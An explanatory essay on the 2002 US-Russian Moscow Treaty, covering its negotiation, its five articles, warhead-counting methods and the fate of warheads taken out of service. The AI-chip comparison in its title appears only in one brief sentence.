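# The 2002 Moscow Treaty: nuclear reductions without warhead destruction, compared with storing AI chips

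## What the treaty said and how it was negotiated

The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT), commonly called the Moscow Treaty, was a nuclear arms agreement between the United States and Russia. Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed it in Moscow on 24 May 2002. It committed each country to hold no more than 1,700 to 2,200 strategic nuclear warheads, those intended for long-range missiles and bombers, by 31 December 2012. The treaty entered into force on 1 June 2003 and lapsed on 5 February 2011, when the more detailed New START treaty replaced it.

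The treaty has five articles and fewer than 500 words, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) At a Glance*. It is so short because it omits most of what earlier nuclear treaties spelled out. It does not define a warhead, set out a verification procedure, or require either side to destroy a warhead, a missile or a launcher. A government could meet the limit by taking warheads off missiles and storing them. The negotiators disagreed on this point from January 2002 until a few weeks before the signing. An international agreement to take surplus AI chips (processors specialised for training and running AI models) out of use could likewise require the parties either to destroy the chips or only to store them.

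### Warheads, delivery vehicles and launchers

A strategic nuclear force has several parts, and a treaty can deal with each separately. The warhead is the part that explodes. The delivery vehicle carries it to the target, and can be a heavy bomber, a land-based intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) or a submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM). A missile also needs a launcher, which may be an underground silo, a submarine tube or a road vehicle. One missile can carry many warheads. Russia's SS-18 carried ten, and an American Trident submarine had 24 missiles that could each carry up to eight. A country can therefore make large cuts in its deployed warheads without giving up any missiles.

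The least drastic way to reduce nuclear forces is downloading, in which crews take some of the warheads off a missile that stays in service. The warheads go into storage, and because the missile keeps the space for them, crews can later put them back, which is called uploading. Elimination goes further and destroys a delivery vehicle or launcher by procedures that a treaty lays down. Under the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START, or START I), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control*, a party had to blow up or excavate a missile silo, remove the launch tubes from a submarine, and either cut the wings and tail off a bomber or convert it so that it could no longer carry nuclear weapons. Elimination leaves the warheads intact. Only dismantlement affects the warhead itself. Technicians take it apart so that it is no longer a weapon, although the government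 may keep the parts.

The Moscow Treaty required none of these steps in particular. It set a number and left the method to each side.

### The five articles

The preamble expresses the two countries' hopes for partnership and cites the presidents' joint statements from Genoa in July 2001 and Washington in November 2001. It also mentions START and the disarmament article of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

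The treaty's only limit is in Article I, which says each party "shall reduce and limit strategic nuclear warheads" so that its total does not exceed 1,700-2,200 by the end of 2012. On the Congressional Research Service's reading, a country met this obligation if it could show no more than 2,200 warheads on the last day of 2012. Because the article sets no interim targets, either country could pause its cuts or add warheads before then, as long as it stayed within START.

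Article I refers to three earlier statements instead of giving a definition. In the first, of 13 November 2001, Bush promised to reduce "operationally deployed" warheads. The American government used this phrase for warheads on missiles in their launchers and weapons held at bomber bases for use, but not for anything in central storage. Putin's statement of the same day proposed cutting strategic arms by at least a factor of three. A month later he named a level of 1,500-2,200 warheads and asked for "drastic, irreversible, and verifiable" reductions. Article I therefore refers both to a Russian call for irreversible cuts and to an American formula chosen to keep them reversible. It does not reconcile the two, so each side could use its own count.

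A second sentence in Article I lets each party determine the composition and structure of its own forces, a departure from the START treaties. START I had capped the warheads on ballistic missiles and required the elimination of half of the Soviet Union's 308 heavy ICBMs. START II, signed in 1993, would have banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead, which many analysts thought dangerous in a crisis because a single incoming warhead could destroy up to ten.

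Article II states that START remains in force under its own terms. This kept the two treaties legally separate. It also mattered for monitoring, because the presidents declared on the day of the signing that START's provisions would be the foundation for confidence in the new cuts. START was due to expire in December 2009, three years before the Moscow Treaty's deadline. Article III sets up a Bilateral Implementation Commission to meet at least twice a year, but gives it no agenda or stated powers.

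Under Article IV, each country had to ratify the treaty by its own constitutional procedures, and the treaty would remain in force until 31 December 2012 unless the parties extended or replaced it. The warhead limit was therefore due to take effect and expire on the same day.

The article's last paragraph allows a party, "in exercising its national sovereignty", to withdraw on three months' written notice, according to the text in The American Presidency Project's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2002). The party need not give a reason. (The summary in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT)* gives the notice period as 90 days, but the signed text says three months.) The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, START I and START II had a stricter clause, which required six months' notice and a declaration that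 extraordinary events had jeopardised the country's supreme interests. That clause is not much of an obstacle to a determined government, and the United States had used it in December 2001 to leave the ABM Treaty. But it does oblige a government to state a reason and wait six months.

American negotiators had reportedly wanted even looser terms. According to press accounts collected by the Congressional Research Service, they proposed a 45-day notice period for withdrawal and a right to exceed the limit briefly, without withdrawing, if international circumstances warranted it. They gave up little by dropping the second proposal, because the treaty had no interim limits and either side could already exceed 2,200 warheads at any time before the final day.

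Article V provides only for registration of the treaty with the United Nations.

### What earlier treaties had required

No US-Russian treaty before 2002 had required either side to destroy warheads. START I allowed each side 6,000 warheads under its own counting rules, and START II would have lowered the limit to 3,000-3,500. Both treaties regulated missiles, bombers and launchers, and let each country decide what to do with the warheads it removed from them. According to the Arms Control Association, the reasoning was that precise rules for eliminating delivery vehicles would keep the "reduced" warheads from returning to service quickly. Destroying delivery vehicles was the main way to lower the count, though START I also permitted some "downloading", which meant keeping a missile in place with fewer warheads than it was built to carry.

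Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin had meant to go further. At Helsinki on 21 March 1997, they set out the components of a START III agreement that would allow each side 2,000-2,500 strategic warheads by the end of 2007. The *Russia-United States Joint Statement on Parameters on Future Reduction in Nuclear Forces* (1997), published in the Public Papers of the Presidents, states that START III "will include", among other things, measures on the transparency of warhead inventories and the destruction of strategic warheads, to promote the irreversibility of deep reductions and prevent a rapid increase in warhead numbers. The Arms Control Association describes the two presidents as having agreed to "explore" warhead destruction, but the statement uses that word for sea-launched cruise missiles and tactical weapons.

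Even so, it was a promise about the contents of a future negotiation, START III, which was to begin once START II entered into force. The Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, took seven years to approve START II, and did so in 2000 on the condition that the United States also approve several 1997 agreements related to the ABM Treaty. The Clinton administration never submitted those agreements to the Senate, partly because it feared that senators would reject them and attack the ABM Treaty as well. START II therefore never entered into force, and START III remained a framework. On 14 June 2002, the day after the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect, Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II.

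| Agreement | Strategic warheads per side | Delivery vehicles | Warheads taken out of service | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| START I (1991) | 6,000, by START's counting method | Elimination by set procedures, with some downloading allowed | No duty to destroy | Expired December 2009 |
| START II (1993) | 3,000-3,500 | Elimination; ban on ICBMs with several warheads | No duty to destroy | Never in force |
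| START III framework (1997) | 2,000-2,500 | Left to the negotiators | Destruction measures promised | Never concluded |
| Moscow Treaty (2002) | 1,700-2,200 | No duty to eliminate | No duty to destroy | Replaced February 2011 |

Both governments could therefore appeal to precedent in 2002. The Americans were right that START I and START II had let each side keep its warheads. The Russians could answer that those treaties had mostly required each side to eliminate the missiles and launchers, and that Washington had agreed in 1997 that the warheads should be eliminated too. The Moscow Treaty was new in letting a country keep its missiles and launchers as well as its warheads.

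### From Genoa to the opening positions

Bush entered office in 2001 promising to cut nuclear weapons to the lowest number consistent with national security. He wanted to do it without a treaty so that the United States could change course if new threats appeared. In a briefing reprinted by the Acronym Institute (2002), Secretary of State Colin Powell traced the treaty to a speech Bush gave at the National Defense University on 1 May 2001. Putin had less choice about whether to reduce. Each arsenal stood near the START limit of 6,000 warheads, but Russia lacked the money to maintain a force of that size, and analysts expected its arsenal to shrink faster than the American one with or without a treaty. A treaty would at least commit the United States to make reductions too. Russia proposed a formal limit of 1,500 warheads.

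At the G-8 summit in Genoa on 22 July 2001, Presidents Bush and Putin agreed to begin "intensive consultations on the interrelated subjects of offensive and defensive systems". The word "interrelated" mattered to Moscow because it wanted limits on American missile defence as part of any bargain. The Bush administration would give no figures for its own forces until the Defense Department had finished its nuclear posture review, which took until November.

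By then the ABM Treaty was also near its end. Bush gave Putin two options in a telephone call on 8 November, which Meduza's *We speak of our friendship* (2026) describes from a newly declassified transcript. The United States could carry out missile defence tests that broke the treaty and share information about them with Russia, or, if Russia objected, it would withdraw from the treaty. Putin said he would think it over.

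Five days later, at the White House, Bush announced that the United States would reduce its operationally deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 over the next decade, with or without an agreement. He said the two countries did not need "endless hours of arms control discussions", and though he was willing to put the commitment on paper, he thought a handshake would be enough. Putin thanked him, said Russia would try to respond in kind, and asked for a "reliable and verifiable agreement". On 13 December Bush gave formal notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. Putin called the decision a mistake and, in the same statement, pressed for a legal document on cuts in offensive weapons.

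Negotiations proper began in January 2002. General Yuri Baluyevskiy, the deputy chief of the Russian General Staff, came to Washington that month to ask for a legally binding document that would provide predictability, transparency and irreversibility. Russia wanted something close to START with a lower limit. The Bush administration then reported on its posture review, which made clear that the United States planned to store many of the warheads it would take off its missiles. Russia responded by demanding that the treaty require the elimination of those warheads as well, and called the whole package "radical, real, and irreversible" cuts. It feared that if the United States kept both the missiles and the warheads, it could put them back together and exceed the limit fairly quickly.

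The United States first proposed that the two countries exchange letters stating their intentions, perhaps with a joint declaration on transparency. The administration wanted to be able to restore warheads to its forces. It also objected to the cost of elimination and, in some cases, to the side effects. For example, the Navy was converting four Trident submarines to conventional weapons and did not want to remove their launch tubes to comply with a treaty.

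### The argument in Washington

The Bush administration was divided over the form of the agreement. Pentagon officials argued strongly against any binding limit on offensive weapons. Douglas Feith, the undersecretary of defense for policy, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in February that he saw no reason to dictate the size and composition of Russia's forces by legal means, and that it would be imprudent to fix American capabilities "in stone". Some in the Pentagon preferred that, if anything had to be binding, it be only the procedures for verifying deployed warheads.

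Powell, by contrast, wanted a legally binding agreement because he thought it would help Putin against domestic critics of his policy towards the United States. In early February he told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the result would be legally binding, either as an executive agreement, which a majority of both houses of Congress could approve, or as a treaty, which needs two-thirds of the Senate. In March Bush came round to Powell's view, saying that "there needs to be a document that outlives both of us", but he did not say which kind.

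The Senate helped settle whether the agreement would be a treaty. In mid-March, Senators Joseph Biden, a Democrat, and Jesse Helms, a Republican, wrote to the White House and reportedly demanded that Bush submit it as one. They argued that significant obligations on deployed strategic warheads required the Senate's consent. Biden and Helms agreed on little else in foreign policy, so the letter was a sign that both parties would defend the Senate's prerogative. The White House did not agree immediately, but one official later acknowledged that the senators' position had contributed to its change of mind.

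### Russia gives way on the warheads

Also in mid-March, Sergei Ivanov, the Russian defence minister, conceded that each country might keep its surplus warheads "stored or shelved" for a while, though both would eventually have to eliminate them. This was the decisive shift on warheads, but Russia still wanted the reductions to be hard to reverse, so it turned its effort to the missiles. If the treaty counted each missile as carrying the most warheads it could hold, and let a country lower its count only by destroying missiles, there would be no missiles to put the stored warheads back on.

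Two other White House records from these weeks have since become public. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute at George Washington University, obtained transcripts of the Bush-Putin conversations through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. In the White House's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (2002) for 27 March, Bush told Putin that the Americans had listened closely to Sergei Ivanov and had discussed Russia's concerns about the "response force". By this he almost certainly meant the stored warheads that the United States could return to service. He promised only to keep working on the issue.

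A second record, the White House's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (2002) for 2 April, shows that a draft existed by then, with the disputed wording in brackets. Putin said Russia had sent more proposals, which Powell and Foreign Minister Igor Ivanov would discuss on 10 and 11 April. Neither president argued about the substance, and they spent more of the call on American poultry exports, a NATO-Russia summit and the Middle East. This was a single conversation, and the hard bargaining was happening elsewhere, but nothing in it suggests that Putin was ready to risk the May summit over what happened to the warheads.

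By the end of April it was clear that the United States would keep its delivery vehicles and an unspecified number of stored warheads. Russia appears to have accepted this in early May. On 13 May Bush announced that the two countries had reached an agreement and that it would be a treaty. The presidents signed it on 24 May.

The treaty's title had also been difficult to settle. According to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, the Americans did not want the word "arms" in it, because a treaty that reduced strategic arms might seem to require the elimination of weapons, as START did. The administration gave the Senate a similar explanation, saying that "strategic offensive arms" had traditionally meant delivery vehicles and launchers, while this treaty limited only warheads. The English phrase "strategic offensive reductions" leaves open what is being reduced. Russian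 grammar requires a noun there, so the Russian title refers to reductions in strategic offensive "potentials".

### Legal form for Russia, content for the United States

According to the Congressional Research Service, the treaty's content followed American proposals, while its form followed Russia's wish for a binding document. The two were not equally important. At the signing, Putin described the treaty as the practical implementation of what he and Bush had agreed the previous November at Crawford, Bush's Texas ranch (transcript in Public Papers of the Presidents, 2002). This is almost literally true of the central number, because the limit in Article I is the range Bush had announced the week of the Crawford meeting, before any negotiations.

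The two sides' bargaining positions largely explain why each got what it did. Bush had said he was ready to make the cuts alone, so he did not need a deal with Russia to achieve them. Russia also could not credibly threaten to keep a large force. If the talks had failed, the United States would still have had its preferred number and complete freedom over the rest, while Russia would have had a shrinking arsenal and no American commitment. Once it was clear that the text would not interfere with American plans, Washington no longer cared much about the document's form. Conceding on form pleased the Senate and rewarded Putin for his help after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

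Russia valued having a formal treaty because it would bind Bush's successors and keep rough parity as Russian forces declined. It also showed Putin's critics at home that the United States still dealt with Russia as an equal in this one field. It is doubtful how firmly the treaty bound either country, since each could leave on three months' notice without an explanation.

In *Negotiating Stability*, Brandon Cortino (2025), a nuclear policy specialist whose research group interviewed people connected with the talks, calls the treaty something of a consolation prize for Russia after the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. His chronology is off, since Bush announced the warhead cuts a month before he gave notice of withdrawal. But Bush came close to telling Putin about the withdrawal in a call on 8 November, which makes Cortino's interpretation more plausible than the public dates alone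 suggest. Russia got nothing on missile defence in the treaty's articles. It got only a reference to the Genoa statement in the preamble, and a separate joint declaration that promised information exchanges and possible cooperation.

The two governments also had different ideas of what the treaty would lead to. The Acronym Institute reported after the summit that Moscow hoped the treaty would be the basis of a new process covering further reductions and missile defence, while the Bush administration was confident it had removed arms control as an irritant in the relationship. Baluyevskiy said within days of the signing that the question of stored warheads was still open and that the new commission could take it up. The United States did not share that view, and the discussions never took place.

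### Approval and replacement

The US Senate consented to ratification by 95 votes to 0 on 6 March 2003. Republicans liked the freedom the treaty left to American planners, and many Democrats hoped it would be a first step towards deeper cuts. The Foreign Relations Committee had approved a resolution of ratification by 19 to 0 on 5 February, with a binding condition that the president report every year on both countries' progress. These reports partly made up for the missing interim limits. On the floor, senators defeated two amendments that would have added more conditions. One, requiring annual intelligence reports on the ability to monitor Russian compliance, failed by 45 to 50. The other, requiring the president to consult Congress 60 days before withdrawing from the treaty or extending it, failed by 44 to 50.

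Russia's Duma postponed its vote on 18 March in protest at the American decision to invade Iraq. According to Meduza, Putin told Bush by telephone the same day that relations between their countries were as important as ever. The Duma approved the treaty on 14 May by 294 votes to 134, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The treaty did not require a country to give reasons for withdrawing, but the Initiative cites reports that the Duma's ratification law named two situations in which Russia should consider it: a significant build-up of strategic offensive forces by another country or group of countries, and the deployment of a missile defence capable of seriously weakening Russia's nuclear force.

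Bush and Putin exchanged the instruments of ratification in St Petersburg on 1 June 2003, and the treaty took effect immediately. Barack Obama's administration later negotiated a successor, New START, with definitions, counting rules and inspections of the kind Russia had wanted in 2002. The two countries signed it on 8 April 2010, and under its terms it superseded the Moscow Treaty when it entered into force on 5 February 2011. This was almost two years before the 31 December 2012 deadline for the Moscow Treaty's one numerical obligation, which therefore never fell due.

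## How the treaty counted warheads

Article I of the Moscow Treaty limited each side's "strategic nuclear warheads" without defining the term. A strategic warhead might be on a missile in a silo, in a bunker at a bomber base, or in a central depot, and a country's total depended on which of these places counted. In mid-2009 the United States had 2,126 strategic warheads by one official counting method and 5,916 by another.

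The treaty stated its warhead limit loosely, as a range of 1,700 to 2,200 instead of a single ceiling, though only the upper figure had legal effect.

### Each side's own definition

For its own count the United States used Bush's phrase "operationally deployed", and the State Department later spelled out exactly what that covered. Powell gave the definition to senators in July 2002, in the hearings published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaty on Strategic Offensive Reduction* (2002). The United States would count:

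- reentry vehicles on ICBMs in their launchers (a reentry vehicle is the casing that carries a warhead back through the atmosphere);
- reentry vehicles on SLBMs in their launchers on board submarines;
- nuclear weapons loaded on heavy bombers or stored in the weapons storage areas of heavy bomber bases.

Whether a weapon counted depended on its location, not its condition. If the Air Force moved a bomb from a bomber base to a central depot, the American total fell by one, and it rose again if the bomb came back. The one exception was a small number of spare warheads that the United States would keep at the bases but leave out of the count. On missiles, only nuclear reentry vehicles counted, so a missile with a conventional warhead would add nothing to the total.

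Powell went a little further than the text when he told the committee that the treaty required both countries to reduce their operationally deployed warheads. That phrase appears in none of the five articles. Senator Biden, who chaired the hearing, noted that such testimony would become part of the authoritative record of what the treaty meant. The record could settle the treaty's meaning in American law, but not for Russia.

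Russia never supplied a definition of its own. Article I cites two statements by Putin, but neither dealt with warheads in storage. During the talks, Russian negotiators wanted START-style counting and suggested that Russia would reach the limit by eliminating or converting missiles, launchers and bombers, but they did not commit to this. Both countries could therefore have announced 2,200 warheads at the end of 2012 using different definitions without either breaching the treaty.

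### The START attribution rule

START's negotiators had avoided the problem of locating each warhead by counting something else. They agreed on a number of warheads for each type of missile and bomber. Each party then counted its missiles and bombers of each type, multiplied by the agreed number, and added up the results:

START total = sum, over all types, of (delivery vehicles of that type × warheads attributed to that type)

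For missiles, the number of warheads attributed to each type usually matched the number it carried. A party could lower its total by removing warheads from a type of missile ("downloading") and registering the smaller number, or by destroying launchers under the treaty's procedures. Until then, each silo or submarine tube still counted as if it held a missile with the full attributed load.

The numbers for bombers were more arbitrary. A bomber without cruise missiles counted as one warhead, although a B-2 could carry 16 bombs. An American bomber with cruise missiles counted as ten warheads but could carry up to 20, while a Russian one counted as eight but could carry up to 16. START therefore undercounted the weapons on bombers, and it overcounted those on missiles that had some of their warheads removed. The Congressional Research Service estimated that the United States could deploy around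 7,100 warheads while staying within START's limit of 6,000 counted warheads.

The table applies both methods to single items of American equipment, using the attributed loads for 2009. For a working submarine, it uses four warheads per missile, the most that the Congressional Research Service's projection for the Moscow Treaty implies.

| Item | START count | Moscow Treaty count, by the US definition |
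|---|---|---|
| Trident submarine in service, 24 missiles with four warheads each | 24 × 8 = 192 | 24 × 4 = 96 |
| Trident submarine in overhaul | 24 × 8 = 192 | 0 |
| Trident submarine converted to conventional weapons, launch tubes kept | 24 × 6 = 144 | 0 |
| Empty silo of a Peacekeeper ICBM | 8 | 0 |
| B-52 bomber with cruise missiles | 10 | Weapons on board or in storage at the base |
| B-1 bomber, no longer equipped for nuclear missions | 1 | 0 |

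### The American force under both methods

The Congressional Research Service compared three versions of the American force: the one START covered in July 2009, the one the Pentagon had planned for START II, and a projection for the Moscow Treaty.

| Warheads on | START I count, July 2009 | Planned START II force | Projected Moscow Treaty force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 1,600 | 500 | 450-500 |
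| SLBMs | 3,264 | 1,680 | 1,056-1,152 |
| Bombers | 1,052 | 1,276 | 500-850 |
| Total | 5,916 | 3,456 | 2,200 |

The three totals in the bottom row use different counting rules, so they can't be read as a steady decline. Under START I, 206 bombers count as 1,052 warheads. Under START II, 97 bombers would have counted as 1,276, because each would have counted as the number of weapons it was equipped to carry. The last column counts only the warheads the United States would have had on its missiles and at its bomber bases.

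The Trident force accounts for more than half of the difference between the first column and the last, and it is simple enough to follow through. In 2009 START still covered 18 submarines with 24 tubes each, or 432 missiles. The total of 3,264 fits 336 missiles at eight warheads and 96 at six, and the 96 are almost certainly those of the four converted submarines. The Moscow Treaty count starts from the same 18 submarines:

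1. Leave out the four converted submarines, and the total falls by 96 × 6 = 576.
2. Leave out two more in overhaul, and it falls by 48 × 8 = 384.
3. Count the 288 missiles on the other twelve at four warheads each instead of eight, and it falls by 288 × 4 = 1,152.

That leaves 1,152 warheads, the top of the projected range. The United States could get there without destroying a submarine or a launch tube. In the first two steps, 960 warheads leave the count because of what the Navy is doing with the submarines, while in the third, crews take warheads off the missiles.

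The counting method made less difference for Russia, which was retiring old missiles and submarines instead of keeping them with fewer warheads. Russia's force counted as 3,897 warheads under START in July 2009. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), outside experts estimated in January 2010 that Russia had close to 2,600 operationally deployed warheads, though Moscow had not officially declared a number. Russia's START count was about 1.5 times the estimate of its deployed warheads, compared with nearly 3 times for the United States.

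### What left the count

The four converted submarines were the *Ohio*, *Michigan*, *Florida* and *Georgia*. Each was to carry up to 154 conventional cruise missiles, according to *Faking Nuclear Restraint*, a critique by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. Armed with ballistic missiles instead, the four could together have carried nearly 800 strategic warheads. Two of the remaining 14 Trident submarines would be in overhaul at any time. The Air Force assigned many of its heavy bombers to conventional units from day to day, but wanted to keep them able to deliver nuclear weapons.

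The Congressional Research Service calculated that the United States would have had nearly 4,000 warheads, not 2,200, if everything these submarines and bombers could carry had counted. At eight warheads per missile, the four converted submarines would account for 768 of the difference and the two in overhaul for 384, which leaves roughly 600 for the bombers. The total is higher than the 3,456 planned under START II, partly because that plan would have eliminated the four converted submarines. It appears to count only the warheads actually carried on the twelve working submarines, so any empty spaces on their missiles would add to it.

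The number of warheads counted for bombers was not tied to the number of bombers. In 2006 the Pentagon announced that it would reduce its B-52 fleet to 56 aircraft, but Congress required it to keep 76. The Congressional Research Service left its projection unchanged at about 500 B-52 cruise missiles, because the extra aircraft would not raise the total unless the Air Force also put more weapons at their bases.

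Excluding the submarines is easier to defend than excluding the bombers. The converted submarines carried conventional missiles, and the two in overhaul carried none. Since two would always be in overhaul, twelve was a fair count of the submarines available on any given day. The bombers, however, could still deliver nuclear weapons, and the Air Force could reassign them by order.

According to the Arms Control Association, Senator Carl Levin, the Democratic chairman of the Armed Services Committee, objected at a February 2002 hearing that the plan kept a force structure nearly identical to the one recommended in 1994. He said the bomber and submarine forces would remain "exactly the same".

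### The case for counting actual warheads

The Bush administration argued that its counting method was more honest than START's. At the Department of Defense's *Special Briefing on the Nuclear Posture Review* on 9 January 2002, a reporter asked whether the United States was abandoning START's counting rules. J. D. Crouch, an assistant secretary of defense, replied that those rules still applied to START. He described the new figure as "truth in advertising", with "no phantom warheads", meaning that it was the number of weapons the United States would actually deploy.

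START's totals included warheads that were no longer deployed. The Air Force finished deactivating its 50 Peacekeeper missiles in September 2005 but kept the silos, which still counted as 400 warheads nearly four years later. Another 47 came from B-1 bombers that no longer had nuclear missions. The American count is therefore a better measure than START's of how many warheads could be used at short notice. Jozef Goldblat's *The 2002 Treaty on Strategic Offensive Reductions* (2002) is severely critical of the treaty and calls its arms control benefit "meagre", but accepts that cutting the warheads available for instant launch might make an accidental or unauthorised nuclear war less likely.

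Goldblat's complaint was that both countries could rearrange their arsenals, or even enlarge them, and still comply. START's method had an advantage here which the American one lacked. An attributed warhead disappeared only when a party changed the registered load or destroyed the launcher, so the total was at least a rough guide to what the force could carry later. By the American method the total fell as soon as a warhead was moved, and the capacity to carry it could remain. (The American number was also harder for an outsider to check.)

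Senators raised this point at the July hearing. John Kerry told Powell that there was "a certain fiction here" (Boese 2002, *Senate Reviews U.S.-Russian Nuclear Reductions Treaty*). Powell later told Biden, "The treaty will allow you to have as many warheads as you want." Reporters at the January briefing had asked Crouch a similar question, and he had denied that the figure was misleading, on the grounds that the administration had explained exactly what it covered.

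He was right about the figure, but the administration was less careful in describing the size of the reduction. Powell told the committee that the treaty would bring both countries nearly two-thirds below current levels. For the United States, that calculation starts from about 6,000 warheads, counted by START's rules, and ends at 2,200, counted by the American definition. Under START's rules, the American total hardly changed, going from around 6,000 at the start of 2002 to 5,916 in July 2009. Powell's fraction is still about right for warheads ready for use, which Goldblat put at 5,000-7,000 in 2002. But it does not apply to the missiles, submarines and bombers, most of which the United States kept.

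### No interim limits, and one date

The treaty's one limit was due to take effect and lapse on the same day, 31 December 2012, and Biden asked at the July hearing how binding it could be. It would have been very hard to enforce, because neither government could accuse the other of exceeding the limit before it applied, or after the treaty expired, unless they had agreed to extend it. The Congressional Research Service noted that in theory both sides could go above 2,200 as soon as the treaty lapsed.

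Before the treaty's deadline, a country could keep its warheads deployed for most of the decade and make its reductions near the end, or go down to 2,200 in 2007 and back up to 4,000 in 2010. START's limit of 6,000 applied until December 2009. For the next 14 months, until New START took effect, no treaty limited how many strategic warheads either country could have on its missiles on a given day, even though the Moscow Treaty was in force.

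Powell said that the Bush administration had not sought any milestones because it wanted to make its reductions at whatever pace it chose. The Pentagon planned to reach about 3,800 warheads by fiscal year 2007 and to decide later how to make the remaining cuts. Crouch explained that at periodic "assessment points" it might speed up the reductions, level them off, or increase the force again, depending on world events and on how well new systems such as missile defences were working. General Richard Myers, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Admiral James Ellis, who commanded American strategic forces, both told senators that this flexibility was among the treaty's main attractions.

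According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Nuclear Review Retains Old Posture* (2002), the first phase consisted of cuts already planned for START II. It would remove 500 warheads with the Peacekeepers, 800 with the four Tridents and 1,000 from Minuteman III missiles. The Carnegie Endowment also pointed out that the schedule would end five years later than the one Clinton and Yeltsin had set at Helsinki.

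Several Democrats asked what danger could require the freedom to halt or reverse the cuts, when even 1,700-2,200 warheads far exceeded the arsenal of any country but Russia. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld conceded that this was "a lot", but said a force of that size would persuade allies that they did not need their own nuclear weapons and discourage other nuclear powers from trying to match the United States. That was an argument for having 2,200 warheads, but it did not explain why the United States might need more. On that question, Rumsfeld said more generally that nobody could predict the future and that a dramatic change in the world might call for a build-up.

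The Senate required an annual report listing American force levels as of the previous 31 December and giving a "best estimate" of Russia's. It also encouraged the president, in a non-binding declaration, to finish the reductions early.

The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks nuclear arsenals, reported in February 2009 that the United States had already come down to 2,200 deployed warheads, more than three years before the deadline. This is poor evidence that milestones were unnecessary, because the United States had planned the cuts regardless of the treaty. Powell had told the senators in 2002 that "what we are doing in this treaty, we were going to do anyway". The early finish therefore tells us little about how well a single deadline would hold a government that had changed its mind.

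## What became of the warheads taken out of service

The Moscow Treaty limited the warheads that each country kept ready for use but set no rules for the rest. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists estimated in *United States Moves Rapidly Toward New START Warhead Limit* (2010) that the United States removed about 3,436 strategic warheads from its missiles and bomber bases between the treaty's signing and the end of 2009. Some of the removed warheads went into reserve, and a few hundred returned to service on a different missile. Many others joined a queue for dismantlement, which still held about 2,000 warheads in 2023.

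### The four states of a removed warhead

An American warhead that has left its missile or bomber base can be in any of four states. The table lists them by how much work it takes to return the warhead to service, from least to most.

| State | Condition | What must happen before it can return |
|---|---|---|
| Active reserve | In working order | Crews bring it out of storage and put it on a missile or bomber |
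| Inactive reserve | Whole, but without the parts that wear out | Technicians fit new parts, then crews load it |
| Retired | Whole, but outside the military stockpile and awaiting dismantlement | The government reverses its decision, technicians replace any missing parts, then crews load it |
| Dismantled | In pieces, with the plutonium core in storage | A factory builds a warhead around the core |

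The parts that wear out are called limited-life components. Bleek, in *Nuclear Posture Review Released, Stresses Flexible Force Planning*, gives batteries as an example. Another is tritium, a radioactive gas that strengthens the explosion and decays by about 5 per cent a year. A warhead without these parts will not work as designed, but it still has all its nuclear components. Bleek reports estimates of 2,500 warheads in the active reserve at the start of 2002 and another 2,500 in the inactive reserve.

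When a warhead is retired, the Defense Department removes it from the stockpile and the Energy Department, which runs the dismantlement plant, takes it over. The warhead may then remain intact for years awaiting dismantlement.

When technicians at the Pantex Plant in Texas dismantle a warhead, they remove and store its plutonium core, known as the pit. Kile, Fedchenko and Kristensen (2008), in *World nuclear forces, 2008*, put the number of pits at Pantex at about 15,000. At the time, the United States could make only about ten new pits a year, so the old ones were worth keeping for any future production. However, a country that wants to use stored pits has to manufacture warheads, which is much more work than loading existing ones.

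### The responsive force

The plan to keep removed warheads came from the Bush administration's Nuclear Posture Review. According to Bleek, J. D. Crouch said at the January 2002 briefing that the United States would destroy some of the removed warheads and assign others to a "responsive force" that could add to the deployed force within weeks, months or years. The responsive force would be part of the active reserve but distinct from it, though Crouch did not say how the two would differ. He also said the administration had made "no final decisions" on the number of warheads.

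Outside analysts expected the responsive force to be large. The Carnegie Endowment wrote that the majority of the removed warheads would stay in the active stockpile, and the Congressional Research Service wrote in *The Nuclear Posture Review* (2002) that "many" would go into the responsive force.

The Clinton administration's 1994 review had already created a "hedge" of stored warheads because officials feared a resurgent Russia. The Bush administration kept the hedge in 2002 even though it said it no longer planned its forces around a Russian threat. It said it instead needed capabilities against a range of unspecified dangers. Within hours of Crouch's briefing, Russia issued a statement that reductions should not take place solely "on paper".

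The Pentagon did not mean to put every stored warhead back on a missile, though. Linton Brooks headed the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for warheads. He wrote in a letter to Congress, included in NNSA's *Administration Plans Significant Reduction In Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2004), that reserve warheads could enlarge the deployed force or replace deployed warheads that developed safety or reliability problems. The United States could hardly make new pits, so it had good reason to keep spares as replacements even if it never intended to reverse its cuts. But the same warhead could serve either purpose, and Russia could not tell which one Washington intended.

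Brooks also argued that reserve warheads became more important as the deployed force shrank, and that the country could safely keep fewer of them if it had a working production complex. The Obama administration was making the same case by 2010. At a briefing that May, an official of the U.S. Department of Defense (2010) said that further reductions would be possible once the country could "hedge by the infrastructure as opposed to having spare weapons".

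### The American record under the treaty

The two governments were slow to begin. Their officials first formally briefed each other on progress in Geneva on 8-9 April 2004, ten months after the treaty took effect. The Arms Control Association reported that neither side had decided how it would make its cuts.

Most of the public evidence on American warheads comes from the State Department's annual reports to Congress. Boese noted in *U.S. Reports on Nuclear Treaty Implementation* that they gave no exact figure for deployed warheads until the October 2006 report, which was six months late. The figures below are all official and cover warheads that were "operationally deployed" by the American definition.

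| Date | US deployed strategic warheads |
|---|---|
| End of 2005 | 3,878 |
| End of 2006 | 3,696 |
| Start of 2008 | 2,871 |
| 5 February 2009 | 2,203 |
| May 2009 | 2,126 |
| End of 2009 | 1,968 |

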